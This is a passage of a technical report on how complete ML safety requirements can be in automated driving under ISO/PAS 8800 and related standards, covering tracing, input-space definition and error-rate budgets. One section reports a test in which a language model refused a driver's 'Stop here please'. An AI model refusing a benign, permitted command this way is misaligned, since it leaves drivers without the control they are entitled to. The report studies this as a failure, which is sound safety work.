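All of this assumes there is a perception component to write requirements for. In a conventional automated car, as Hoss and colleagues describe it, perception software passes a list of nearby road users to the planning software. Engineers can set requirements on that list. The list may omit a pedestrian, include one who isn't there, label a pedestrian as a cyclist or give the wrong speed for a road user.

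End-to-end driving removes or weakens this boundary. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end model. A monolithic model is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. A modular model has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but engineers train the parts together.

In 2017, when end-to-end driving was mostly a research experiment, Salay and colleagues argued that the unit level of ISO 26262 no longer exists in such a system. Even if someone found a part of the network that detected pedestrians, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO not encourage end-to-end driving, and the 2018 report left it out of scope. Developers have pursued it anyway, and Kou and colleagues describe it as moving towards deployment on real roads.

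Most of the partial specifications in the table don't apply to a monolithic model. The model never outputs "pedestrian", so engineers can't check its output against a rule that pedestrians are under 8 feet tall. They can still set requirements on what the car does, such as slowing down beside parked vehicles, and Nolte and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. But engineers must then get from vehicle behaviour to a trained network in one very large step, while the usual advice for automated driving is to take more and smaller steps.

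Kou and colleagues try to recover some of those steps by analysing how developers build the model. They start from STPA, a method that treats a system as a control loop and looks for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late. They extend it to development, so that leaving tunnel entrances out of the training scenes also counts as an unsafe control action. Their case study is a modular system for Level 3 highway driving. One chain in it runs as follows:

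1. The perception module is poor at detecting small objects on the road, such as debris or lost cargo.
2. Possible causes are too few examples in the training data, bad annotation, and a network design that handles small moving targets poorly.
3. The developers must therefore build a dedicated data set with annotation standards for small obstacles, and improve the network design.

Kou and colleagues' method identifies requirements that an analysis of the finished car could miss. But these are mostly instructions to developers and do not define how to measure success. The example does not specify how small an obstacle the car must detect, or from how far away. Another requirement asks for "low-latency" sharing between modules without giving a time. Applying the method also requires knowing what the modules do, so it would be harder to use on a monolithic model. Kou and colleagues leave aligning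 the method with ISO/PAS 8800 to future work.

Requirements for formal verification are narrower but more exact. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies formal verification to end-to-end steering in poor visibility by translating the physical disturbance into a set of inputs over which a verifier can bound the network's behaviour. This partial specification constrains steering rather than recognition. It can cover conditions between the test cases, but a bound on steering in fog does not establish that the car will brake for a person in the fog.

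Such proofs remain uncommon. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public evidence of safety still consists of benchmark results. It predicts that practical systems will need separate mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car drives. Salay and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism in 2017, a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours from which the ML component may choose. The envelope would need its own requirements, but engineers might be able to specify those completely.

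### Language models from outside suppliers

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, appraised the use of large language models in vehicle control against ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. They point out that AI companies develop these models for general use, and that a carmaker who buys one has no control over the training data or training decisions.

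This undermines the other half of Salay and Czarnecki's adapted requirement. A carmaker can't usefully specify a training set that another company has already collected from the web for a different purpose. The carmaker can still specify its own test data, choose between models, write instructions for the model and monitor the model's behavior.

To see what might go wrong, the researchers ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to select a driving command. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three selected a command to stop.

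The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of the commands. This agreement doesn't measure correctness, because the rule itself makes mistakes, such as selecting a lane change to the left for "Please speed up". The delays are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. Gemini's slowest response took 105 seconds, or nearly 1.5 kilometres at the same speed. Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they occur. Newer models have replaced these four, so the delays in particular may be out of date.

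They treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that matches human values and the system's intended purpose. They find that the document covers value alignment in only a few short sections. Its suggestions include adversarial testing, an ethical framework and reward modelling (training a model on judgements of its answers), but the supplier mostly controls reward modelling.

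A carmaker could address this refusal without a theory of human values by requiring the system to obey a request to stop whenever stopping is safe, and by setting a maximum response time. It is harder to show that a model trained for general conversation will meet that requirement however the driver phrases the request. Further training on driving commands might help, but Feakins and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour. The carmaker would therefore have to test the new version against every requirement, including those the old version had met.

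## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require of a complete set?

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 contains the rules for writing requirements on an AI system. It is about 15 pages long, and ISO's free preview shows only its headings, but two public documents restate much of it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists objectives and requirements from the clause and applies them to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins works at the University of York and sits on the British counterpart of the ISO subcommittee that prepared ISO/PAS 8800. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson) presents the clause in slides for a webinar by Jama Software, which sells requirements management tools. Neither document reproduces the whole clause, and their wording may differ from ISO's in places.

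They agree closely on the three objectives:

1. Specify a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements that is sufficient to ensure AI safety.
2. Refine the requirements using what the team learns from development, verification and validation.
3. Specify the limitations of the AI system over its input space (the inputs it must handle), so that the team can pass them on to the developers of the encompassing system.

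The first objective goes further than the completeness criterion in ISO 26262, under which each level of requirements has to implement the level above. Mickle and Nelson quote the definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors, whether caused by faults or functional insufficiencies. So the set has to be complete relative to a level of risk. A team could implement every allocated safety requirement and still miss the objective if the network has a weakness that nobody working on the vehicle anticipated. But, as under ISO 21448, the team doesn't have to foresee every situation.

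The other two objectives make sense only if the first version of the set will have gaps. They are also easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether a team revised its requirements after testing, while deciding whether a set is "sufficient to ensure AI safety" requires a judgement about the future. In Hawkins's list, the word "complete" appears in the objective but not in any of the requirements meant to achieve it, which are mostly about tracing, justification and reporting.

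### The tracing rule

The tracing rule is meant to connect each refined AI safety requirement to the problem it addresses. For the pedestrian-braking demonstrator SMIRK, a reviewer could apply it like this:

1. Take one requirement, such as "identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds".
2. Look for a source outside the AI system. This can be an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario. Here it is the requirement that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
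3. If there is no such source, look for a possible insufficiency of the AI system that the requirement addresses. The link can go to a factor that influences the insufficiency, to its root cause or to a triggering condition. "Detect pedestrians with the sun behind them" would trace to low sun.
4. If there is no source of either kind, the requirement breaks the rule, and the team has to find a source or delete the requirement.

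Step 3 matters a great deal for a learned component. The requirement "identify pedestrians" doesn't indicate that the network will do badly on backlit images, so a team that only broke down the allocated requirements might never write one about backlighting. Because the insufficiency only has to be potential, the team can add this requirement before anything has gone wrong.

A requirement can satisfy the rule by tracing to a false assumption. For example, a requirement to detect upright pedestrians could trace to the assumption that pedestrians are upright. Hawkins lists no step like Zave and Jackson's, in which somebody confirms that the assumption is true.

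### Missing requirements

It helps to write the rule out. Let R be the set of AI safety requirements and S the set of sources. The tracing rule is:

for every r in R, there is some s in S that r traces to.

Completeness needs something closer to the reverse:

for every s in S, the requirements in R that trace to s are together enough to deal with s.

Tracing upward from requirements to sources can find requirements with no purpose, but it cannot detect a missing one. If somebody deletes the requirement about backlit pedestrians, every remaining requirement still has its source, so the set still satisfies the tracing rule. The same is true after any number of deletions, even if no requirements remain.

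(There is a partial exception. Say a reviewer finds a requirement to record the colour of a pedestrian's clothes, with no source. An engineer may then remember that the network often misses people in dark coats, which nobody had listed. The stray requirement has exposed a missing source, though only because someone happened to write it down.)

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* uses a worked example to show how a well-traced set of requirements can still have a gap. Engineers at Qualcomm considered a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that the software places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road next to one, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving. The engineers derived nine requirements for the module that checks the car's location and gave a source for each.

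Now follow one influencing factor, GPS error, downward through the nine:

- The module may lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the GPS error is up to 5 metres.
- If the error exceeds 10 metres, the module must recalibrate or switch to other sensors.
- If the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow down.

When an error builds up slowly to 7 metres, the accuracy requirement no longer applies and neither of the other two has been triggered. A further requirement makes the system alert the driver when the module's confidence score drops below 0.80, but this wouldn't help if the module were wrong but its score stayed high. A 7-metre error could well be enough to put the car on the wrong one of two parallel roads. All nine of the paper's requirements would pass upward tracing, so finding the gap takes a downward check. The paper presents the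 nine as a proof of concept and accepts that more may be needed.

Skoglund and colleagues worked downward in their study of a network that estimates battery charge. ISO 26262 lists typical ways a sensor can fail: its signal can go out of range, be offset, get stuck at a plausible value or oscillate. The researchers assigned each safety measure that the standard lists for sensors either to the network or to a simple monitor that can block the network's output. From these assignments, they concluded that the network still had to handle all four failures.

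This worked because somebody had already made a list of failures. But the list was for conventional sensors, and Skoglund and colleagues added at least two considerations for a learned sensor, which were the quality of the training data and whether the data stays valid as conditions change. A downward check covers only the sources on the list it starts from. If a triggering condition isn't in S, neither direction of tracing will find it.

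### Justifying the requirements

A link alone doesn't show that a requirement is strong enough, so clause 9 also requires the team to justify the refined requirements. According to Hawkins, the requirements must be "reasonable" either for ensuring that the AI system achieves its allocated safety requirements or for preventing or mitigating functional insufficiencies.

Mickle and Nelson give an example of a refinement that would need this. They start with the requirement that the probability of a network missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The input space may be too complex for anyone to compute this probability, so they replace the requirement with two others. The network must produce no double miss in 10⁸ hours of driving, and the team must demonstrate sufficient diversity, such as different types of pedestrians.

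The numerical part is easy to justify. If double misses occur at a constant rate and none occurs in 10⁸ hours, the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, which is over 30 times better than required. Testing this would be much harder, because a thousand cars would have to drive day and night for more than 11 years. The calculation also applies to the car's later driving only if the pedestrians in the test resemble the ones it will meet. Most of the justification therefore depends on the diversity requirement, which is meant to ensure this resemblance but is the hardest part to measure, since it sets no number for "sufficient".

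It also matters whether the team has to justify each requirement or the whole set. A team that justifies requirements one at a time can give ten good justifications and not notice that an eleventh requirement is missing. To justify the set, it has to start from an allocated requirement and argue that the refined ones together achieve it, which is a downward check. Hawkins's wording fits justifying the whole set somewhat better, because it describes the refined requirements, in the plural, ensuring the allocated ones. Mickle and Nelson's summary fits justifying each requirement, because it describes how "the AI safety requirement" addresses what it traces to.

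So the public text clearly demands the upward check. It demands a downward check from the allocated requirements only on the more generous reading of the justification duty, and it never asks for one from every source. Hawkins warns that the report leaves out some of the document's requirements, so the full text may contain such a rule. Requirements from later clauses, which Hawkins also lists, make up some of the difference:

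| Duty | Where the check starts | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing (clause 9) | Each AI safety requirement | A requirement without a source |
| Justification (clause 9) | The refined requirements and their purpose | Requirements too weak for their source |
| Safety analysis of the design (clause 10) | The allocated safety requirements | An allocated requirement the AI system can't meet |
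| Safety validation (clause 12) | The allocated safety requirements | An allocated requirement the AI system fails once it is in the vehicle |

The last two do run downward, but they start from the allocated requirements, so they miss everything the team should have derived from insufficiencies. They also come later, when a missing requirement is harder to add. A team could close part of the gap earlier by applying ISO 26262's completeness criterion to its AI safety requirements, since it already has to use that standard for hardware and ordinary software faults.

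The rules for data seem to be stricter on this point. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes the link between AI safety requirements and dataset requirements as bidirectional, so a reviewer should be able to start from a safety requirement and find the data requirements that serve it. I see no obvious reason why the link between AI safety requirements and the requirements one level above them shouldn't be bidirectional too.

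### Reporting what the AI system can't do

Clause 9 requires the AI team to identify whether the AI system does not fully conform to its AI safety requirements or fulfils them for only part of the input space. The team must report either case to the developers of the encompassing system.

The stop-sign example in Hawkins shows how the second might come up. The network must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision at every level of fog, from none to high. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. In tests, the chosen network reached 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If high fog is worse than that, the network meets its requirement for only part of the input space, and the team has to report this. Hawkins suggests that the two teams might then renegotiate, for example by limiting the system's operation to a certain level of fog.

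Skoglund and colleagues add that an AI system may fall short because it generalises poorly to new operating conditions, and that the vehicle's designers can respond by adding redundancy. They also describe using a monitor like the one in their battery study. But a monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every type of failure the AI component can have. Otherwise the AI component keeps some of those requirements, and the team has to work out which.

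The reporting duty is probably the most useful rule in the clause for completeness, because another team then has to deal with any gap that the AI team can't close. Covering that gap can add requirements. If the system may only operate in light fog, for example, something in the car has to measure fog. The duty also applies only to gaps that the AI team has found. If nobody tests the network in sleet, there is no failure to report, and the records look the same as they would if the network worked well in sleet.

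The results of this phase go into three work products, the documents that a reviewer can expect to see:

- the input space definition;
- the AI safety requirements;
- the known insufficiencies of the AI system, with the parts of the input space where they occur.

None of them is a table mapping each source to the requirements that cover it. A reviewer who wants one would have to build it by reversing the links, and the table would include sources without requirements only if the team had kept a separate list of sources.

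### Sources and feedback

The workflow in clause 9 starts from a definition of the AI system. According to Mickle and Nelson, this definition includes the allocated safety requirements, the input space definition, the functional requirements, the affected stakeholders, and the interfaces with the encompassing system and the environment. The stakeholders are a welcome addition because a team that had to list everyone its system affects would be less likely to forget people who aren't customers, such as pedestrians.

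The other starting point is an annex that lists twelve general safety-related properties of AI systems. They include robustness, predictability, bias and fairness, and distributional shift over time (real inputs gradually becoming different from the training data). The team may need requirements for each property. Some properties concern the model, while others concern the development process or the organisation, so an AI safety requirement doesn't have to be about the network.

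A reviewer can use this list for a downward check by asking, for each of the twelve items, which requirements deal with it or why none are needed. The Qualcomm engineers derived requirements from three of them: robustness, reliability, and bias and fairness. The annex is informative, meaning it offers non-binding guidance, so a team can leave out the other nine without breaking a rule.

The team uses these starting points to refine existing requirements or derive new ones for its application, including requirements that support safety measures during operation. Clause 9 also suggests considering factors such as the number of training samples needed, thresholds for missed and false detections, deliberate attacks like a defaced stop sign, and privacy laws that limit what data a team can collect in a region. The team then reports any insufficiencies to the people responsible for the encompassing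 system.

The team can later revisit the requirements in response to safety analysis, testing or experience on the road. Hawkins describes the stop-sign example as a single pass through a process that would normally be highly iterative. A claim of completeness therefore always applies to a particular version of the set, and a team that makes the claim should be able to name that version.

Feedback can lead a team to tighten an existing requirement or to add a missing one. The Qualcomm engineers describe a loop in which the team estimates the remaining risk from tests and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Tightening them would not add the missing requirement about a GPS error of 7 metres, and it could hide that omission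 by lowering the average risk.

To find a missing requirement, the team has to ask why a test failed. Skoglund and colleagues describe first estimating the risk, then looking for the root cause, and then choosing a countermeasure. The root cause may be in the requirements, the data or the design of the model. If it is in the requirements, the team has found an insufficiency of specification and can write the requirement that would have prevented the failure. A team under time pressure will be tempted to adjust a threshold instead, because that is faster.

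### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/IEC 22440

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, starts from the safety case rather than a set of requirements. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), it identifies problems specific to neural networks, including vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. This requirement is close to the justification duty in ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 also contains long lists of topics, and a safety case must address many of them or explain why they don't apply. This is a downward check from a list that the developers didn't write, so it can catch things they would never have thought of. It is more direct than anything in the public text of clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, though it can't catch a topic that is missing from the lists.

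ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. According to ISO, its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so it probably adds no competing rule on how to derive AI safety requirements. ISO also names ISO/TS 5083 among the documents a team can use for the hazard analysis. For completeness, ISO/TS 5083 may therefore matter more as a source of the allocated requirements that clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 takes as given.

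The ISO/IEC 22440 series will cover AI in safety functions across all industries, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the first part as setting requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The series is less settled than the other two documents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), which will contain the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

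Mickle and Nelson expect the series to replace ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods without setting requirements. The report lists the lack of a specification written in advance as a problem for verification and validation. It also warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases. ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by requiring a team to write, trace and justify requirements even without a full specification.

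## What must be specified before the AI safety lifecycle can begin?

An AI team needs a description of the AI system and its surroundings, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls the AI system definition, before it can refine and trace requirements. Most of this definition comes from other teams' work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. If those teams omit night driving, for example, the AI team can follow every rule in clause 9 and still write requirements that don't cover it.

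### The AI system definition

The table below shows where each of the six parts of the definition comes from, with examples from pedestrian braking. It draws on two tables that Mickle and Nelson adapt from ISO/PAS 8800. Those tables link the activities in ISO/PAS 8800 to clauses of the older standards.

| Part of the definition | Where it comes from | In pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated safety requirements | Functional and technical safety concepts (ISO 26262-3, clause 7, and 26262-4, clause 6); specification and design (ISO 21448, clause 5) | Identify pedestrians when the time to collision is under four seconds |
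| Input space definition | Item definition (ISO 26262-3, clause 5); ISO 21448, clause 5, for the semantic part | City streets in light rain, seen by one type of camera |
| Functional requirements | ISO 21448, clause 5 | Give the position of each pedestrian in the image |
| Affected stakeholders | No clause named | The driver, pedestrians, people in the car behind |
| Interfaces with the encompassing system | ISO 21448, clause 5 | Images come in and detections go out |
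| Interfaces with the environment, if any | No clause named | None, if the camera is outside the AI system |

The two safety concepts in the first row are the documents in which engineers assign safety requirements to parts of the vehicle's design and work out how the system will meet them.

The interfaces include, where applicable, the "ASIL capability" of the AI system's inputs, meaning the strictest integrity level those inputs can support. If a camera supports only ASIL B, the AI team can't meet an ASIL D requirement using its images alone, however well they train the model.

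Nolte and Maurer point out that the older standards put little emphasis on stakeholders' needs, so the list of stakeholders is probably the part most likely to be missing. The AI team may have to write its own.

Some functions fall outside ISO 21448, so more of their specification must come from ISO 26262. For the battery estimator that Skoglund and colleagues studied, the item definition would have to cover most of what clause 5 of ISO 21448 covers for pedestrian braking. The estimator's input space would include temperature, battery age and discharge rate, since all three affect how hard the charge is to estimate.

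The AI team also sends information back to the other teams. Besides reporting known insufficiencies, it supplies the ISO 21448 work with triggering conditions, evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and measures for use after the car is on the road, according to Mickle and Nelson. The other teams may then change the definition that the AI team started from.

### Semantic and syntactic input space

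The semantic input space describes scenes in the world, and the syntactic input space describes the data that reaches the AI system. For the semantic input space, Hawkins uses an operational design domain (ODD) specification that follows the structure in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023).

ISO 34503 divides an ODD into scenery elements (things with a fixed location, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, lighting and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each class branches into finer attributes, and engineers must give an objective measure for every attribute they use. They can add attributes that the standard lacks and make one attribute depend on another. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

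An ODD that includes an attribute also includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so an ODD that lists "rainfall" with no limit includes cloudbursts. If the car can only handle light rain, the engineers have to specify a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour.

ISO wrote the standard mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, but the structure also works for a driver-assistance function like pedestrian braking. Here is a short definition with illustrative figures:

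| Part | Attribute | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Scenery | Local and distributor roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h |
| Semantic | Environment | Rain below 2.5 mm per hour, no snow, daylight or working street lights |
| Semantic | Dynamic elements | Car at up to 50 km/h; pedestrians standing, walking or using a wheelchair |
| Syntactic | Resolution | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, with a 60-degree horizontal view |
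| Syntactic | Frame rate | 30 images per second |
| Syntactic | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, at most 20 dead pixels |

The two parts constrain each other. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian four seconds away is 55.6 metres from the car. At that distance, a standing adult 1.7 metres tall is about 51 pixels high in this camera's image, and someone lying across the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, is about nine. If the team adds people lying down to the semantic definition, it may also need a higher-resolution camera, and the encompassing system team usually chooses the camera.

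Hawkins describes a pre-processing step that enforces the noise limits. It evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It can also reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, so developers can assume that the network never receives them.

But the pedestrian is still in the road when the system rejects the image. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 26.2 metres to stop, which left about 29 metres, or two seconds, to spare. If the system rejects every image for more than those two seconds, the car no longer has room to stop. Hawkins suggests that a rejection could trigger a safe state in the encompassing system, which for emergency braking might mean telling the driver that the function is off. The interface then needs a rejection signal, and somebody has to specify how soon it must arrive.

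A condition can also be inside one part of the definition and outside the other. The semantic definition above includes light rain, but drops on the lens could push an image past the noise limit. The function would then switch itself off in weather it is supposed to handle. A reviewer who checked the two parts separately would probably miss this conflict.

### What counts as suitable?

Clause 9 requires the team to refine the input space definition "to the degree suitable for initiating the AI safety lifecycle". ISO's public contents list shows that the subclause on this refinement starts and ends on the same page, so it can't contain much guidance on what "suitable" means.

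The rule looks circular because the team needs an input space definition to start the lifecycle, yet that definition is one of the documents that clause 9 produces. Hawkins expects the definition to become more detailed as the team learns which features of the environment affect the AI system's output, and nobody can fully learn this until there is a network to test.

The team can break this circular dependency by working in versions, each building on the one before. It can base the first version on earlier products, published weaknesses of similar networks and the conditions that human drivers find hard. The team then trains and tests a network and, if the network performs poorly on wet roads at night, adds those conditions to the second version. ISO 34503 likewise allows engineers to build an ODD iteratively.

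A more serious problem is that the rule is hard to break. Any team that has started can claim that its definition was suitable for starting. A reviewer could hold the team to something firmer if the team wrote down its criteria beforehand, for example:

- Two engineers who look at the same scene agree on whether it is inside the input space.
- The definition settles every condition that an allocated requirement depends on, such as the top speed behind the four-second threshold.
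- The people collecting data can tell from the definition what to collect.
- A list of open points gives a date by which somebody will resolve each one.

The right level of detail also depends on the task. In the hazard analysis described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers include only conditions that affect the consequences of a hazardous behaviour, which keeps the list of scenarios manageable. They leave out rain at this stage, because it makes a failure to brake more likely but doesn't change what happens after one. An AI team has to consider rain because the team needs to find out when the network fails.

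ISO 34503 also allows a team to narrow the ODD during development, which can make a set of requirements look more complete than it is. Suppose the network performs badly in rain and the team removes rain from the ODD. The requirements may now cover the whole input space, but the car will still encounter rain. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions in which the car will operate. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in that domain and calls for measures to reduce the risk where the domain extends beyond the ODD, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves its ODD. If the team records the target domain separately, reviewers have a reference that stays the same when the ODD is narrowed because of poor network performance.

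### Operating conditions derived from data

Experts normally write the ODD early in a project. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded data instead. They work at the German Aerospace Center, and their method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, such as speed or altitude. It has five steps:

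1. Set some records aside for calibration and remove duplicates from the rest.
2. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. The function equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance, and it is wider where other points are close by.
3. Combine the functions into a single score for any condition x, using the formula α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)).
4. If there are records known to lie outside the ODD, narrow the functions that contribute most to their scores until those scores fall below a set limit.
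5. Use the calibration records to choose a threshold that excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

For example, if a condition is near two records that each contribute 0.6, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The same data and settings always give the same ODD, regardless of the order of the records, so an assessor can reproduce it.

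Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the correct ODD. They used 622,110 records for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the correct ODD. But with the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The records didn't cover large areas of the ODD, and the 10% limit applies only to conditions like those in the records.

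The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data and tested points from it, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of them and the new method accepted 4%. Supplying points from the region as known exclusions reduced the new method's rate to about 0.6%.

It is less clear how well this would work for street scenes, which need many parameters. In an artificial test with five parameters, sparse data and a fixed threshold, the derived region overlapped the correct one by at most 3% with the method's default width setting and by up to 59% with another. Calibrating the threshold kept the share of wrongly excluded conditions at its target but doesn't remove the need for enough data.

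Christensen and colleagues also warn that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and omits safe ones that don't. If a test fleet never encountered a person lying in the road, the derived ODD would exclude that situation. If nobody had recorded posture as a parameter, the ODD couldn't even specify that people lying in the road were excluded.

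The method therefore seems more useful for checking an expert's ODD than for replacing it. If the expert includes light rain at night and the derived ODD does not, the team may need more data. If the derived ODD includes a condition the expert left out, the specification may have a gap.

### Error rates for Level 3 driving

Even with a precise input space, the AI team still needs to know how often the network may fail within it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects mainly that ISO/PAS 8800 takes this failure rate as given. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

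The objection applies to Level 3 because the driver isn't watching. With an attentive driver, one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a team can check that rate on the road. At Level 3, safety depends mostly on the sensors and software. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk target down to components but, according to the paper, is vague about how. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which they can't do for a perception system because occasional misses are unavoidable.

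Hawkins's stop-sign example gives the objection some support. An analysis in line with ISO 26262 is supposed to determine how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins gives neither the analysis nor the number.

The BMW framework starts from the vehicle and works down to the components, then calculates back up to see whether the vehicle meets its target. The paper illustrates it with simplified figures:

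1. **Set a target for the vehicle.** If human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, their rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated car must do better, with a safety margin.
2. **List the hazardous scenarios and give each a provisional share of the risk.** In one of them, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. Its share is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.
3. **Calculate how often the system may fail.** The scenario occurs once every 50 hours, a car that doesn't react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. The system may therefore fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters.
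4. **Design the system so that no single component has to be that reliable.** The car has separate camera, lidar and radar channels, and brakes when at least two of them call for it.
5. **Measure how often each channel fails, and what makes several fail together.** The engineers use road data and experiments on a test track.
6. **Simulate the whole system, compare the risk with the target, and change the design if it is too high.**

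The voting arrangement greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The framework estimates their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so the estimated probability of two or more failing together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers testing only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

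This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but often they don't. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. The track experiments must be designed to find such shared causes. In an example with computer-generated data, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time missed the effect of the blocking vehicle's angle, while 96 runs that covered every combination of factors found it.

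In the paper's example, the first simulation of the blocked lane gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. This rate, from one scenario alone, was over seven times the limit for the whole car. High speed was the main cause, so the engineers capped how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, setting the cap so that the car met its target.

Supporters of ISO/PAS 8800 could reply that the AI team needs only a provisional error rate to begin. The BMW framework also starts with provisional budgets, which its engineers reallocate among scenarios as results come in. ISO/PAS 8800 allows similar adjustments, because the AI team can refer a requirement back to the encompassing system level. The BMW framework does the breakdown at that level and then uses ISO/PAS 8800 to develop the ML components, so the two are fairly compatible.

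This is a good answer to whether the lifecycle can begin, but a weaker one to whether the requirements are complete, because a team can't show that its requirements are sufficient for safety while the error rate they are based on is still a guess.

The BMW framework can't guarantee completeness either. Its developers know of no method that is certain to identify every hazard. The total risk is a sum over the listed scenarios, so a forgotten scenario makes the car look safer than it is. The framework therefore includes monitoring of customers' cars, and the manufacturer can switch the function off on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster.

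## How do requirements from outside become measurable requirements on the model?

Once the vehicle team has settled how often a function may fail, the AI team has to turn that figure into something it can measure on a network. The figure is about events on the road, such as missed stop signs, but the team tests a network by running it on images. Hawkins works through the steps between the two for stop signs:

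| Step | Requirement | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-level figure | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | Signs |
| Safety requirement SR1 | Detect the sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where it is within 80 metres | Frames with a sign |
| Safety requirement SR2 | A limit on detecting signs that aren't there | Frames without a sign |
| Safety requirement SR3 | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Metres |
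| Model requirement MLR1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Model requirement MLR2 | The same score over listed weather, lighting and other conditions | A score from 0 to 1 |

A requirement changes units several times, and each change can lose part of the original. Hawkins doesn't test the steps with numbers. The speeds, frame rates and sign counts in the next two subsections are illustrative, and the arithmetic isn't from Hawkins.

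### From missed signs to missed frames

The permissible chance of missing any one sign is the permissible number of misses divided by the number of signs the car passes. If the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes one sign per mile, it may miss one sign in 1,000. In a town with four signs per mile, it may miss only one in 4,000, so the figure depends on where the car drives.

SR1 then refers to frames instead of signs. Hawkins justifies this change on the grounds that each sign appears in many frames, so the car has many chances to detect it. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a sign within 80 metres appears in about 57 frames. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in all 57 would be below 10⁻⁷⁴.

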